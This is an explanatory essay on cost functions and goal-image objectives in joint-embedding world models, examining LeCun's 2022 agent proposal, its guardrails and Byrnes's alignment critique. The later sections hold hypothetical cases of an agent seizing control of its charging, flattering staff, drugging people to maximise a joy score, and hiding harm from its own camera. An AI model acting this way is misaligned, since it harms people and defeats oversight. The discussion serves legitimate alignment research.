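# Cost modules and goal-image objectives in joint-embedding predictive world models

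## How a joint-embedding world model plans with a cost

A world model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts how an environment will change, including how it would change if an agent took a given action. A robot can use one to plan by trying out actions inside the model and carrying out those with the best predicted outcome. The systems described here compare outcomes using an explicit cost, a number that the planner tries to minimize.

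*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Yann LeCun, 2022) proposes a complete agent that plans with a world model and a cost. The cost has a hard-wired part and a part that the agent learns. This design puts the agent's objective in one place, where people might be able to inspect it. The robot planners that researchers have built since then mostly use a simpler cost, the distance between a predicted outcome and a photograph of the goal. It is unclear whether either design makes the objective easier to check or only moves the difficulty somewhere less visible.

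### Predicting embeddings and not pixels

An encoder is a network that turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a latent state, also called an embedding: a vector or grid of vectors that stands in for the observation in all later computation. Sizes vary a good deal. The small model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe in *LeWorldModel* uses one vector per frame. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, encode a frame as a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, which is more numbers than the frame itself has. A second network, the predictor, takes a latent state and an action and computes the next latent state. In symbols, with o for an observation, a for an action and a hat for a prediction:

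z(t) = Enc(o(t)), ẑ(t+1) = Pred(z(t), a(t))

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a model trained to predict the embeddings of missing or future data rather than the data themselves. In rough outline, when a JEPA is trained for a robot, the encoder embeds two consecutive frames, and the predictor computes the second embedding from the first and the action in between. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the predicted and real embeddings.

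A joint-embedding world model avoids predicting pixels because most of them are unpredictable and few of them matter. LeCun's examples are the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. Dawid and LeCun explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) that a model that must make a single prediction of such a scene produces the average of all the possible pictures, which is a blur. An encoder can drop the leaves and keep the position of a car, but a cost computed from the latent state cannot respond to anything the encoder has dropped.

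JEPAs are one of three main lines of work on world models in *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026). Another predicts a compressed state step by step, often with a decoder that reconstructs the image, and the third generates future video directly. Only 5 of the survey's 163 implementation papers are about JEPAs, though it probably undercounts them because it focuses on generative models.

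JEPA training can fail through representation collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector, so the predictor is always right but the latent state is useless. One common remedy is to freeze an encoder that has already learned from a large image collection, as Zhou, Pan and colleagues did in *DINO-WM* (2024). The other is to train the encoder and predictor together with a regularizer, an extra penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out. Maes and colleagues use a regularizer and point out that a world model with a frozen encoder can represent only what that encoder represents.

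### One planning cycle

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a marked spot. LeCun's account of planning and the later robot planners share the same cycle:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame into a latent state.
2. The planner proposes candidate action sequences, say five pushes each.
3. The predictor computes the latent state after the first push, takes that result as its input for the second push, and so on to the end of the sequence. One such pass is a rollout.
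4. The cost turns the predicted states into a single number for each candidate.
5. The planner changes the candidates to lower that number, and repeats steps 3 and 4.
6. The arm carries out the beginning of the best sequence, the camera takes a new frame, and the cycle starts again.

Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. The robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, observes the result, and plans again. LeCun notes that forward models of this kind have been standard in optimal control since the 1950s. Training the model, instead of writing down equations of motion, is newer. Replanning matters more with a learned model because the predictor works on its own earlier outputs and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows, as Maes and colleagues point out. A short horizon keeps the errors small but leaves out later consequences. Designers choose how much of a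 plan the robot carries out before replanning. The planner in V-JEPA 2 carries out one action, while DINO-WM's released planner carries out the whole plan.

Step 5 needs a search method. LeCun leaves the choice open but prefers following the gradient of the cost where the cost is smooth enough. The robot planners mostly use the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences at random, keeps the best few, and samples again around those. Zhou and colleagues tried both methods on their model, and the cross-entropy method did better.

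In a simple example, a gripper moves along a rail and its latent state is a single number. The current state is 1, the goal is 3, and the predictor adds the action to the state. The cost is the squared difference between the predicted state and the goal. The planner samples five actions from a normal distribution, keeps the two with the lowest cost, and fits a new normal distribution to them.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
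|---|---|---|
| Bell curve at the start | mean 0, spread 2 | mean 1.8, spread 0.8 |
| Five sampled actions | −2.5, −1, 0, 1, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1, 2.9 |
| Predicted states | −1.5, 0, 1, 2, 3.6 | 1.8, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.9 |
| Costs | 20.25, 9, 4, 1, 0.36 | 1.44, 0.36, 0.09, 0.01, 0.81 |
| Two cheapest actions | 1 and 2.6 | 1.7 and 2.1 |
| New bell curve | mean 1.8, spread 0.8 | mean 1.9, spread 0.2 |

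After two rounds the planner returns the mean, 1.9, and the model predicts that the gripper will reach 2.9. If the rail is stiff and the gripper covers only half the distance, it stops at 1.95. The planner starts the next cycle from this observed position and plans another push. The predictor is still just as wrong about the rail, but observing the gripper's position each cycle keeps the error from building up unnoticed.

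The algorithm in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) has the same steps, but uses sequences of many-dimensional actions instead of one number. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) give typical settings in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, a DINO-WM plan consists of 50 numbers. The planner samples 300 plans and keeps 30. It does this 30 times, for a total of 9,000 rollouts before the agent moves.

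### The cost is a separate piece

The first three steps don't favor any outcome. The predictor computes the result of knocking the block off the table as readily as the result of placing it on the mark. The world model only predicts what will happen, so the cost has to specify what someone wants to happen. Zhou and colleagues aimed for this separation and trained their model without rewards so that one model could serve many tasks. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) also treats the cost as interchangeable. It can be a distance to a goal, other penalties, or a mixture.

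The cost returns a number usually called energy, which is lower when a state or plan fits the objective better. Planning lowers the energy by changing the actions while the network's weights stay fixed, unlike training, which lowers a loss by changing the weights. LeCun also uses "energy" for a JEPA's own prediction error, which measures how well one observation follows from another but not whether the second is desirable. Dawid and LeCun caution that combining two separately trained energy models is not straightforward because energies have no natural unit. The same difficulty arises whenever a designer adds several cost terms together.

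LeCun's cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers conditions such as excessive force on the joints, a low battery or closeness to extreme heat. LeCun also wants it to include social drives, such as finding human pain unpleasant. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent can consider consequences beyond the few steps it has simulated. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights of the cost terms for the task at hand. A plan's total cost is the sum of the energies of all its predicted states, so a collision halfway through counts against the plan even if it ends well.

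Goal-image energy is much simpler. Someone supplies a photograph of the desired result, the encoder embeds it, and the cost is the distance between that embedding and the latent state at the end of the rollout. DINO-WM sums the squared differences, while V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner built on V-JEPA 2, sums their absolute values. Nobody has to design a reward or label any data, which explains much of the method's popularity. In this basic form, though, the cost depends only on the last predicted state, not on the path to it. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) describe the cost that joins prediction to planning as one "that nobody trained". They add that the distance doesn't reflect which coordinates of the embedding matter for the task, or whether the goal is likely or implausible under the model.

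One remedy is to train the predictor to recover clean embeddings from noisy ones, then use its error at recovering the goal, given a candidate plan, as the cost of that plan. This replaces the separate distance formula. A person still has to supply the goal, as an image or a typed instruction, so the preference still comes from outside the model.

### What it takes to check an objective

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective whose minimum is what its designers want. LeCun argues that this is comparatively easy. Programming a behavior directly requires an engineer to anticipate every situation, whereas specifying it through a cost "merely requires to design an objective", and the agent adapts its actions when conditions change. The comparison is fair, but it leaves open how hard it is to get the objective right. An agent that finds new ways to lower a good cost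 will also find new ways to lower a flawed one.

We call an objective auditable if people can read it, its inputs track what they are named for, people can predict its minimizers (the states or plans with the lowest cost), and it determines what the agent does. An objective can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

Engineers train a critic to predict how much trouble a state will lead to, but its criterion for trouble is spread over millions of weights and can't be understood by reading them. Goal-image energy is only partly readable. The formula fits on one line, but the target in V-JEPA 2 is a grid of about 360,000 numbers. Zhou and colleagues train an optional decoder that turns latent states back into pictures, which a person can inspect, but the pictures don't show which numbers dominate the distance.

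A cost term with a clear meaning can still fail if the latent state omits the information it needs. Suppose a robot computes a "spilled water" term from its latent state. If the encoder does not represent clear liquid on a pale floor, the term stays near zero while the floor gets wet. JEPA training deliberately allows such omissions because it trades off completeness against predictability, and LeCun writes that the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what is left out. He therefore suggests training extra outputs to predict quantities that designers already know to be relevant, although these outputs do not cover quantities that nobody anticipated. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) includes such an output, which predicts geometric properties that the planner can add to its cost when a task has clear rules.

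A person can understand a cost formula without foreseeing which plans will minimize it. LeCun lists a full energy supply among the possible hard-wired drives. Suppose a delivery robot's cost is one minus the charge level of its battery. Even with an accurate gauge, the plan that minimizes this cost is to sit on the charger forever. Anybody can foresee this when the cost has one term, but it is far from clear that anybody can when there are a dozen weighted terms and a learned predictor between the actions and the score.

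The last check fails when something other than the cost determines the agent's behavior. LeCun's agent has a fast mode, Mode-1, in which a policy network maps the current state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. The agent can train this network to copy the results of earlier planning, but in an unfamiliar situation the network may not choose the action that planning with the cost would have chosen, and someone who had inspected only the cost could not tell.

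Even in full planning mode, the search method affects whether the planner succeeds. Yin and colleagues kept the world models, the costs and the number of rollouts fixed and changed only how the cross-entropy method samples actions. The models they studied read actions in blocks of five. The released planners draw those five actions independently, so the draws largely cancel out and the search seldom tries a sustained push in one direction. The new version draws one action per block and holds it. Over 1,188 simulated episodes with three published models, failures fell from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures (38% at the lower 95% confidence bound) therefore came from the search, because the model and cost were good enough for the planner to succeed with different sampling.

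## What the 2022 proposal says about the cost module

LeCun calls the 2022 text a position paper and writes that earlier authors had already formulated almost all of its ideas. The new part is how the paper combines them into one agent. It fixes some parts of the design, leaves others to training and leaves the rest unspecified. It contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how an agent built this way would behave. LeCun expected that working out the details would probably take many years.

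The agent has six modules: perception, the world model, the cost module, the configurator, an actor, which looks for actions that lower the cost, and a short-term memory, which stores states with their costs. The configurator adjusts all the other modules to suit the task, including the weights of the cost terms. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview from four months before the paper, describes the same six modules. LeCun assumes that all of them are differentiable, so the agent can compute, without trying an action out, how a small change to it would alter the final cost.

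### The formulas and the drives

The cost module takes a latent state s and returns one number, the energy:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s)

TC(s) = Σ v_j TC_j(s)

Each IC_i is a hard-wired intrinsic term. Each TC_j is a part of the critic, which LeCun also calls the trainable cost. The weights u_i and v_j determine how much each term counts. LeCun describes the total as the agent's level of discomfort. The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic part low over the long run.

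LeCun lists many kinds of possible intrinsic cost terms. Some protect the robot from electrical and chemical hazards or drawing too much power. Others teach it skills. For example, one term is low when a legged robot stands up. Terms for curiosity and having an observable effect on the world lead the agent to collect varied data for its world model. Social terms reward human company, praise and joy in nearby people. The cost also rises when the agent wields dangerous tools. The Meta AI preview includes violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints, which are more like rules than drives.

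The protective terms are the easiest to read. An engineer could define one as the force on a joint above 50 newtons, and anyone could check that formula. A term for joy in nearby people is harder to read because no sensor measures joy. It would need some kind of trained recognizer, and LeCun doesn't explain how to build a hard-wired term around one. The proposal therefore supports the readability check for the overall sum and for terms close to a sensor, but it offers little more than names for the social terms. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the design's main difficulty is in the intrinsic cost module.

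LeCun writes that the design of the intrinsic cost module determines the nature of the agent's behavior. Several other parts of the agent's design also affect its behavior, so auditing the agent may require examining more than that module.

### Why LeCun specifies behavior through an objective

LeCun lists four ways to specify what an agent does. An engineer can program a behavior for each condition, or write an objective and let the agent find actions that minimize it. An expert can also demonstrate the behavior, and the agent then copies the expert's actions or infers an objective the expert appears to be optimizing.

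LeCun prefers writing an objective to programming a behavior because an objective is simpler to engineer and works better when conditions change. He doesn't compare it with the two kinds of demonstration, which seem like the stronger competitors when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down.

Another reason is to reduce how much the agent has to learn by trial. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward after each action, so the agent has to act to find out what the reward will be. LeCun's intrinsic cost is a function inside the agent, so it can score a state that the agent has only imagined. If a self-driving car's world model predicted a skid, the car could assign the skid a high cost without first having to skid off the road.

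Dawid and LeCun express this contrast with reinforcement learning by calling the cost function "known". In the 2022 paper, LeCun instead contrasts the design with classical optimal control and describes the cost function as learned. Each description fits part of the module, since engineers write the intrinsic terms and the agent learns the critic. But someone who takes "known" to cover the whole cost will expect to read more of it than the design allows.

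These are good reasons to plan with a cost. They concern engineering effort, adaptability and the number of dangerous trials, and would apply equally to a cost that nobody could inspect.

### Training the critic

The critic learns from the short-term memory. At each time τ, the intrinsic cost module stores a triplet: the time, the state and the state's intrinsic energy, or (τ, s_τ, IC(s_τ)). During training, the critic retrieves a past state together with the intrinsic energy from δ steps later. It then adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between that later energy and its own output for the earlier state:

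‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖²

Suppose a robot is standing at the top of a staircase at time 10, with an intrinsic energy of 0.1, and lying at the bottom at time 13, with an energy of 0.9. If δ is 3 and the critic's output for the top of the stairs was 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49, and training raises the output toward 0.9. If the robot walked down safely another time and ended with an energy of 0.1, the best single output for the two cases is 0.5. The critic therefore learns an average over the robot's past behavior. After the robot learns to use stairs, the critic will overestimate their danger until newer experience outweighs the old.

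LeCun calls this the simplest scenario. More complex versions could predict a discounted sum of future energies, in which later energies count for less, or a distribution of future energies. The general method resembles critic training in reinforcement learning algorithms such as A2C. The paper goes further than the preview, which had left open exactly how to train the critic.

The stored states can be observed or predicted by the world model during planning. Predicted states give the critic more training data, but they also expose it to the world model's errors. If the world model wrongly predicts soft landings, the critic will learn to predict low costs for falls, even if the intrinsic cost term for impact is accurate.

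The stored energy is also a weighted sum, if we take the formulas literally. A heat term of 0.3 adds 1.2 to the stored value when its weight is 4, and 0.3 when its weight is 1. A critic trained on records stored under both weights would mix two scales. Storing each term separately and applying the current weights later would solve this, but LeCun doesn't discuss it.

A bigger complication is that the critic serves more than one purpose. An engineer can test its forecasts of intrinsic cost by comparing them with what happens. But LeCun also wants the configurator to use the critic to set subgoals. The paper's example is checking whether a nut is set on a screw, which a network could learn to do by measuring how far the current state is from that condition. The critic also includes objectives that an agent infers from an expert's behavior. Dawid and LeCun add that changes in the critic represent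 the influence of culture, norms and other people. The loss above doesn't test these other uses, so a critic could predict battery levels accurately and still encode a norm that nobody intended.

### Planning with the cost, and acting without it

LeCun calls the planning mode Mode-2 and describes an episode in seven steps. Six of them make up the planning cycle already described, from perception to action. In the seventh, the agent stores the states and their costs so that it can later train the critic on them. To score a plan, the cost module generally adds up the energies of all the predicted states:

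F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T])

Combined with the simple critic loss, this sum counts some costs twice. Suppose a plan has five steps and the critic predicts the intrinsic energy two steps ahead. The intrinsic terms cover steps 1 to 5, and the critic's outputs cover steps 3 to 7. The sum therefore includes the costs at steps 3, 4 and 5 both directly and as forecasts, which gives those steps extra weight. Adding the critic's estimate only at the end of the plan would avoid most of the overlap. This is a small matter in a position paper, but the extra weight is easy to miss when reading the two formulas separately.

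The total also depends on how the agent handles uncertainty. The world model can predict several possible futures for the same plan, and LeCun suggests minimizing the average cost or a mixture of the average and the variance. For example, if one plan always has a cost of 1 and another has a cost of 0 nine times out of ten and 8 otherwise, the second has the lower average, 0.8, but a planner that penalizes variance heavily enough will choose the first. The cost module assigns the same energies to the same states whether or not the planner penalizes variance, so the difference in choice comes from a rule outside the module.

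For longer tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy. A higher-level planner works with coarse states and long time scales, and its "actions" are conditions for the level below to satisfy. In planning a commute, the higher-level planner might set the condition of being at the train station by a certain time, and a lower-level cost would measure how far the predicted state is from meeting it. This cost is generated by the higher-level planning rather than written by an engineer, so an audit of the agent would have to examine the subgoals as well as the top-level objective.

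Planning takes a lot of computation, and the agent has only one world model, which it can use for only one task at a time. Mode-1, the fast mode, avoids both limits. To train its policy network A, the agent first plans in Mode-2 to find the best actions it can, ǎ[t]. It then adjusts the policy to reduce a divergence D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])) between those actions and the policy's own. LeCun describes this as compiling a skill. An agent can run several such policies at once, each for its own set of tasks, and can also use a policy to supply the first guess when it plans again.

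In Mode-1, the cost module still computes and stores the energy of the current state, which gives engineers a record of how much discomfort the policy's actions led to. But this energy doesn't affect the action, which has already been sent. The policy retains the action that planning selected, but not the cost terms behind the selection. If the weights on those terms later change, the policy may keep producing the old action. LeCun lets the configurator modulate the policy, so in principle it could compensate, but the paper gives no method for keeping the policy and the cost weights in agreement.

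The proposal therefore supports the last of the four checks, that the objective decides what the agent does, only for Mode-2 and only as far as the search succeeds. Mode-1 is meant to take over skills the agent has practiced, so an experienced agent might do much of its routine work without consulting the cost. LeCun also doesn't give a rule for when an agent in an unfamiliar situation should switch from reacting to planning.

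### What "immutable" covers

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". The reason is to prevent a collapse of the agent's behavior or an uncontrolled drift toward bad behavior. An agent that could retrain its own sense of pain might find it easier to stop feeling pain than to avoid injury. The rule covers a fairly small part of the design:

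| Part | What can change it |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic terms, IC_i | Nothing |
| Weights, u_i and v_j | The configurator, from task to task |
| Critic terms, TC_j | Training on stored states and costs, and the configurator |
| Encoder and world model | Training, and the configurator |
| Policy networks | Training on planned actions, and the configurator |

Suppose a kitchen robot has two plans for moving a pot. Plan A takes the pot close to a hot stove. Plan B lifts it over a shelf, which strains the robot's joints. The three intrinsic terms are for joint force, power use and heat. The critic's weight v is 1, and each entry is a total over the whole plan.

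| | Joint force | Power use | Heat | Critic | Total with u = (1, 1, 4) | Total with u = (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, past the stove | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Plan B, over the shelf | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.25 |

With a weight of 4 on heat, the robot chooses plan B and avoids the stove, but with a weight of 1 it chooses plan A. The choice switches when the heat weight passes 2.8. Changing the weight doesn't alter any of the three intrinsic terms the engineers wrote.

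The critic can also reverse the choice, even when the weights stay the same. If the heat weight is still 4 but further training raises the critic's output for plan B from 0.6 to 1.0, plan B has a total cost of 1.8, compared with 1.7 for plan A, and the robot goes past the stove.

LeCun saw part of this problem and warned that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He therefore suggested that the configurator should change only the weights of the intrinsic terms, and reserved more flexible changes for the critic. But changing a weight was enough to change the kitchen robot's plan. LeCun also set no lower limit on the weights. A weight of zero removes its term, and a negative weight would reward what the term was meant to penalize. A stricter design would fix the weights of the safety terms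 as well as the terms themselves, but it would be somewhat less flexible.

The configurator can also affect the intrinsic cost by changing its inputs. The intrinsic terms are computed from a latent state that comes from perception or the world model, and the configurator primes perception to extract whatever is relevant to the task. If it primes perception to find a screw in a cluttered drawer, the latent state might contain less about a hand in the same drawer. LeCun's proposal has no mechanism to protect the information that the safety terms need. Training can also change the latent state, so a fixed cost formula may not keep measuring the same thing.

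LeCun also writes that the gradient of the energy can flow back through perception and the world model, for learning as well as planning. If engineers trained the encoder this way without other safeguards, it could learn to lower the energy by representing hazards less distinctly. In LeCun's proposal, the encoder learns mainly by prediction, which works against this. Still, he assumes that the cost module's inputs track the things they are named for, and he gives no procedure for checking that they do.

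Even where immutability works, a rule against external modifications would also stop an operator from repairing a badly written term in a running agent. Presumably the engineers would correct the term in the next version, but LeCun doesn't describe how.

### The configurator

The configurator chooses the weights, and much depends on them. LeCun gives two reasons for having a configurator. It lets one world model serve many tasks, which saves hardware, and it makes knowledge gained in one task available in others. If the other modules are transformers, a common kind of neural network, the configurator could steer them by adding extra inputs. LeCun says its most important function may be to set subgoals and configure the cost module for them.

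The paper has much less on how the configurator learns to do this. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" of the proposal's least understood parts and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. The Meta AI preview likewise lists how to build and train it as still to be defined.

Training the configurator only to minimize the agent's total energy would not work, because it could set every weight to zero and get a perfect score even if the robot burned itself on a stove. It would need some other standard of success. One option is to score it on the intrinsic terms with fixed weights. Those weights would then define the agent's real long-term objective, and the task weights would only be a means of pursuing it. Another option is to have people judge the results, but the configurator would then learn their judgments in a form as hard to interpret as the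 critic. The paper doesn't choose between these options or propose another.

Without a rule for setting the weights, no one can predict the minimizers of the complete objective. In a small example like the pot and the stove, a reader can work out the best plan for a given set of weights, but cannot tell which weights the agent will use. Predicting the minimizers is the check that the text supports least.

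Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) return to executive control in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They propose System M, a set of internally generated signals that switch an agent between learning from observation and learning from active behavior. A configurator would need something like this, but it would also have to decide how to weigh heat against strain on a joint.

### Guardrails in the later lectures

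LeCun (2023) presents the design in *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a lecture at MIT. The fixed part of the cost is narrower here. It is a guardrail objective, made of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", alongside a task objective that measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The planner applies the guardrail costs to the entire predicted trajectory and the task cost to the final state.

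The two-part diagram is easier to follow than the arrangement in the 2022 paper, where the task enters only through the weights and the critic. The MIT slides still include the older division into a trainable cost and an intrinsic cost with "hard-wired drives". Curiosity, walking and a liking for human company are drives of this sort, but the two-part diagram has no obvious place for them because they don't measure distance to a goal and aren't safety terms.

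The robot planners mostly implement the task half of the cost module. LeCun's *World Models* (2026), slides for a lecture at Brown University, again shows guardrail costs along the whole path in the general design, but the slide on DINO-WM shows only a distance between the last predicted state and a target state. LeCun was by then executive chairman of AMI Labs (Brown University, *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun*, 2026), and the slides list controllable and safe systems among the company's aims.

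Whether a guardrail is a cost or a constraint can change which route a planner chooses. Suppose that passing close to a person adds 0.5 in guardrail cost but shortens the route enough to cut task cost by 0.8. A planner that adds the two costs will take that route because the total falls by 0.3, while a planner that treats the guardrail as a constraint will reject it however much it lowers the task cost. LeCun describes guardrails both ways. In the MIT slides, the agent looks for actions that minimize the objectives, while in the Brown slides, guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints".

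Some of the proposed guardrails would also be hard to write as explicit formulas. The MIT slides apply the design to a dialogue system that plans the embedding of an answer before turning it into words. Guardrail costs would cover factuality, toxicity and style, and LeCun argues that they would remove the need for fine-tuning on human feedback. But a toxicity cost would probably need a trained classifier. Engineers could freeze that classifier and call it immutable. Freezing it would also preserve its mistakes, and it would be no easier to interpret than a critic.

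LeCun's claims for guardrails grew stronger between the first two lectures. In the MIT slides, he concludes that guardrail objectives can make AI systems safe. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concludes that guardrail objectives can make the systems "safe by construction". The planner can apply a guardrail only to states that the world model predicts, so construction alone would at most guarantee that the predicted path is safe. The Harvard slides also list problems to solve, including learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models, in particular preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain.

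In both the MIT and Harvard slides, LeCun's answer to the alignment problem, how to get AI systems to pursue what people want, is trial and error with tests in sandboxed systems. This is also more modest than "safe by construction" suggests. LeCun compares designing objectives to making laws, which people have long done for one another and for organizations. But legislatures amend laws that turn out badly, and guardrails that nobody may modify would need an equivalent, perhaps a revision between versions of the agent. LeCun also wants the base models to be open source, with guardrails that everyone shares. Anyone who can edit the code can delete a guardrail, so immutability would protect the objective from the agent's own learning but not from people.

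Guardrails could still make the agent's plans more predictable than the 2022 cost module does. If engineers treated them as true constraints, with fixed limits that the configurator could not alter, the predicted states in any plan the agent chose would stay within those limits, whatever the task and whatever the critic had learned. This would hold for Mode-2 planning but not for a distilled policy, and it would protect people only as far as the latent states represented the hazard and the predictions were right.

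## Arguments over whether the intrinsic cost can be specified

A drive or guardrail works only if someone can specify it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, argues that nobody knows how to specify the terms that are supposed to make LeCun's agent care about people. In the discussion under his 2023 critique, Byrnes distinguishes the claim that an agent built from LeCun's list of drives would almost certainly want to kill people from the claim that nobody has proposed an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to believe it wouldn't. The second claim is much easier to defend. Byrnes says he could easily make LeCun's list less bad, and an improved list might refute the first claim but not the second.

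The dispute now concerns a company, AMI Labs, as well as a position paper. LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AMI Labs is developing world models with JEPA (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes (2026) extends the critique to any highly capable agent that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by planning with a model, and he names AMI Labs among the efforts he has in mind.

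### Drives that give an agent reasons to seek control

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to use the same means. Power, resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, and so does stopping people from changing the goal. Byrnes borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, which has a reason to keep itself running because it can't fetch coffee if it stops working.

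Byrnes applies this to hunger, pain and curiosity, all of which are on LeCun's list. An agent that wants a full battery may predict that people won't always recharge it. It then has a reason to flatter them into recharging it or, better still for the agent, to get into a position where it can recharge without asking. An agent that wants to avoid pain has similar reasons if people might hurt it or fail to protect it, as does a curious agent if its owners might not give it enough new things to do.

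Suppose a robot's only cost is an empty battery, which counts as 100. Each night there is a 5% chance that the staff forget to plug the robot in, so relying on them has an expected cost of 5. Taking the key to the charging room costs 1 in energy and removes the risk, so the robot takes the key. A penalty of more than 4 for taking the key would prevent this. But if the plan covers ten nights, relying on the staff has an expected cost of 50, and the penalty would have to exceed 49, because the benefit of control grows with the horizon while the penalty applies only once. A hard constraint against taking the key would work at any horizon, but the engineers would have to anticipate the key and everything else that could serve the same purpose.

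This premise depends heavily on what the agent can do. The robot needs a world model that predicts the staff's behavior, a planning horizon of at least one night and some way to reach the key. A planner that chooses five pushes of a block has none of these, so it would have no use for the key even if its cost included a battery term.

An obvious reply is to remove the three drives. Byrnes answers that curiosity may be essential for the agent to work at all, and that many other motivations cause the same trouble, including useful ones such as wanting to design a better solar cell. Planners such as DINO-WM work without a curiosity drive, which weakens the first objection for present-day robots. The second is stronger, because a demanding task can by itself give an agent a reason to seek resources. Removing the drives therefore helps most when the task is short and bounded, and much less with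 the open-ended work that LeCun hopes such agents will eventually do.

Another reply is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and many of them are excellent colleagues. Byrnes agrees but thinks they are good colleagues because of other drives, such as kindness, friendship and respect for norms. Sociopaths also get hungry, and treating them well doesn't reliably make them kind in return. In the 2026 FAQ, Byrnes gives a similar answer to the suggestion that laws and markets would keep a selfish agent in line. Such an agent would cooperate while it benefited from doing so, and it might one day be capable enough that it no longer benefited.

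LeCun's list includes social drives, so the comparison with people is fair. An agent with both kinds of drive would be torn between them, as people are, and Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the social ones to win. In the robot example, the outcome depended on whether a penalty was above or below 49. Predicting which drive wins would require similar numbers, and LeCun doesn't give any. A more basic problem is how the agent would measure the social drives.

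### A detector for human joy

Since LeCun doesn't explain how to build a term for joy in nearby people, Byrnes imagines one way to do it and says openly that he is guessing:

1. Engineers record video while the robot does whatever it does early on, perhaps flailing at random.
2. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether the robot has human company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain.
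3. A weighted average turns the ratings into one score. Pain counts negatively and the other four positively.
4. Engineers train a network to predict the score from a frame, freeze its weights and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes calls the result the Prosociality Score Model. He then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they thank and praise it continually. The scene could score 10 on all four positive questions and show no pain.

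The network in this example may have made no mistake, since the people may really be feeling joy and honest raters might give exactly those scores. The problem is that the five questions leave out consent, health and everything else people want for themselves. More video or a larger network wouldn't fix that, but better questions might. One commenter on the post proposed training the score to predict how people today would judge an outcome if they were properly informed and free of coercion or manipulation. Byrnes accepts that improvements like this are possible. He had offered the heroin scene as one of countless odd cases that such a score would get wrong, not as a forecast.

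Byrnes chose to have his imagined detector read video frames, whereas LeCun's cost module reads latent states. When a commenter pointed this out, Byrnes conceded that latent states might make the score generalize better but said they would also make labeling harder. If somebody feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on which of these the latent state emphasizes, and the raters can't easily tell. Another commenter suggested starting from a large video model and training only a small classifier on its embeddings. Byrnes replied that he had assumed engineers would do something like that, and that the hard problem is elsewhere.

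A more general difficulty is that a detector responds only to what reaches it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a 2025 post, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, because the penalty applies only when something detects the lie. A commenter on the 2023 critique described the equivalent problem for perception, where an agent that finds harm unpleasant can arrange not to see it. If a robot's cost term for human pain uses the camera, and the world model predicts only what the camera will show, a plan that ends with the camera facing the wall gets a low score. Finding that plan doesn't take much intelligence, since an ordinary random search could do it.

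LeCun's design has a partial answer to the problem of lying. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design*, a companion post, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and argues that such rewards lead to scheming. LeCun's cost module instead scores the agent's own predictions. If the world model represents that a listener will end up with a false belief, a cost term could in principle respond to it before the agent says anything, whether or not a supervisor would ever find out. Engineers would still have to train that term to recognize deception in a latent state. If all their examples are lies that somebody caught, the term may learn to recognize only clumsy lies.

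### Two generalization problems and a search that finds both

Even a detector trained with good questions and accurate labels has to judge situations unlike those it learned from, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Byrnes argues that LeCun's agent faces this problem twice. The frozen score has to generalize from the labeled frames to everything the agent will later perceive, and the critic has to generalize from past intrinsic costs to the costs of untried plans. Failures of the score are roughly what alignment researchers call outer misalignment, in which the cost itself rewards the wrong thing. Failures of the critic are a form of inner misalignment, in which the agent misestimates the cost a plan will incur.

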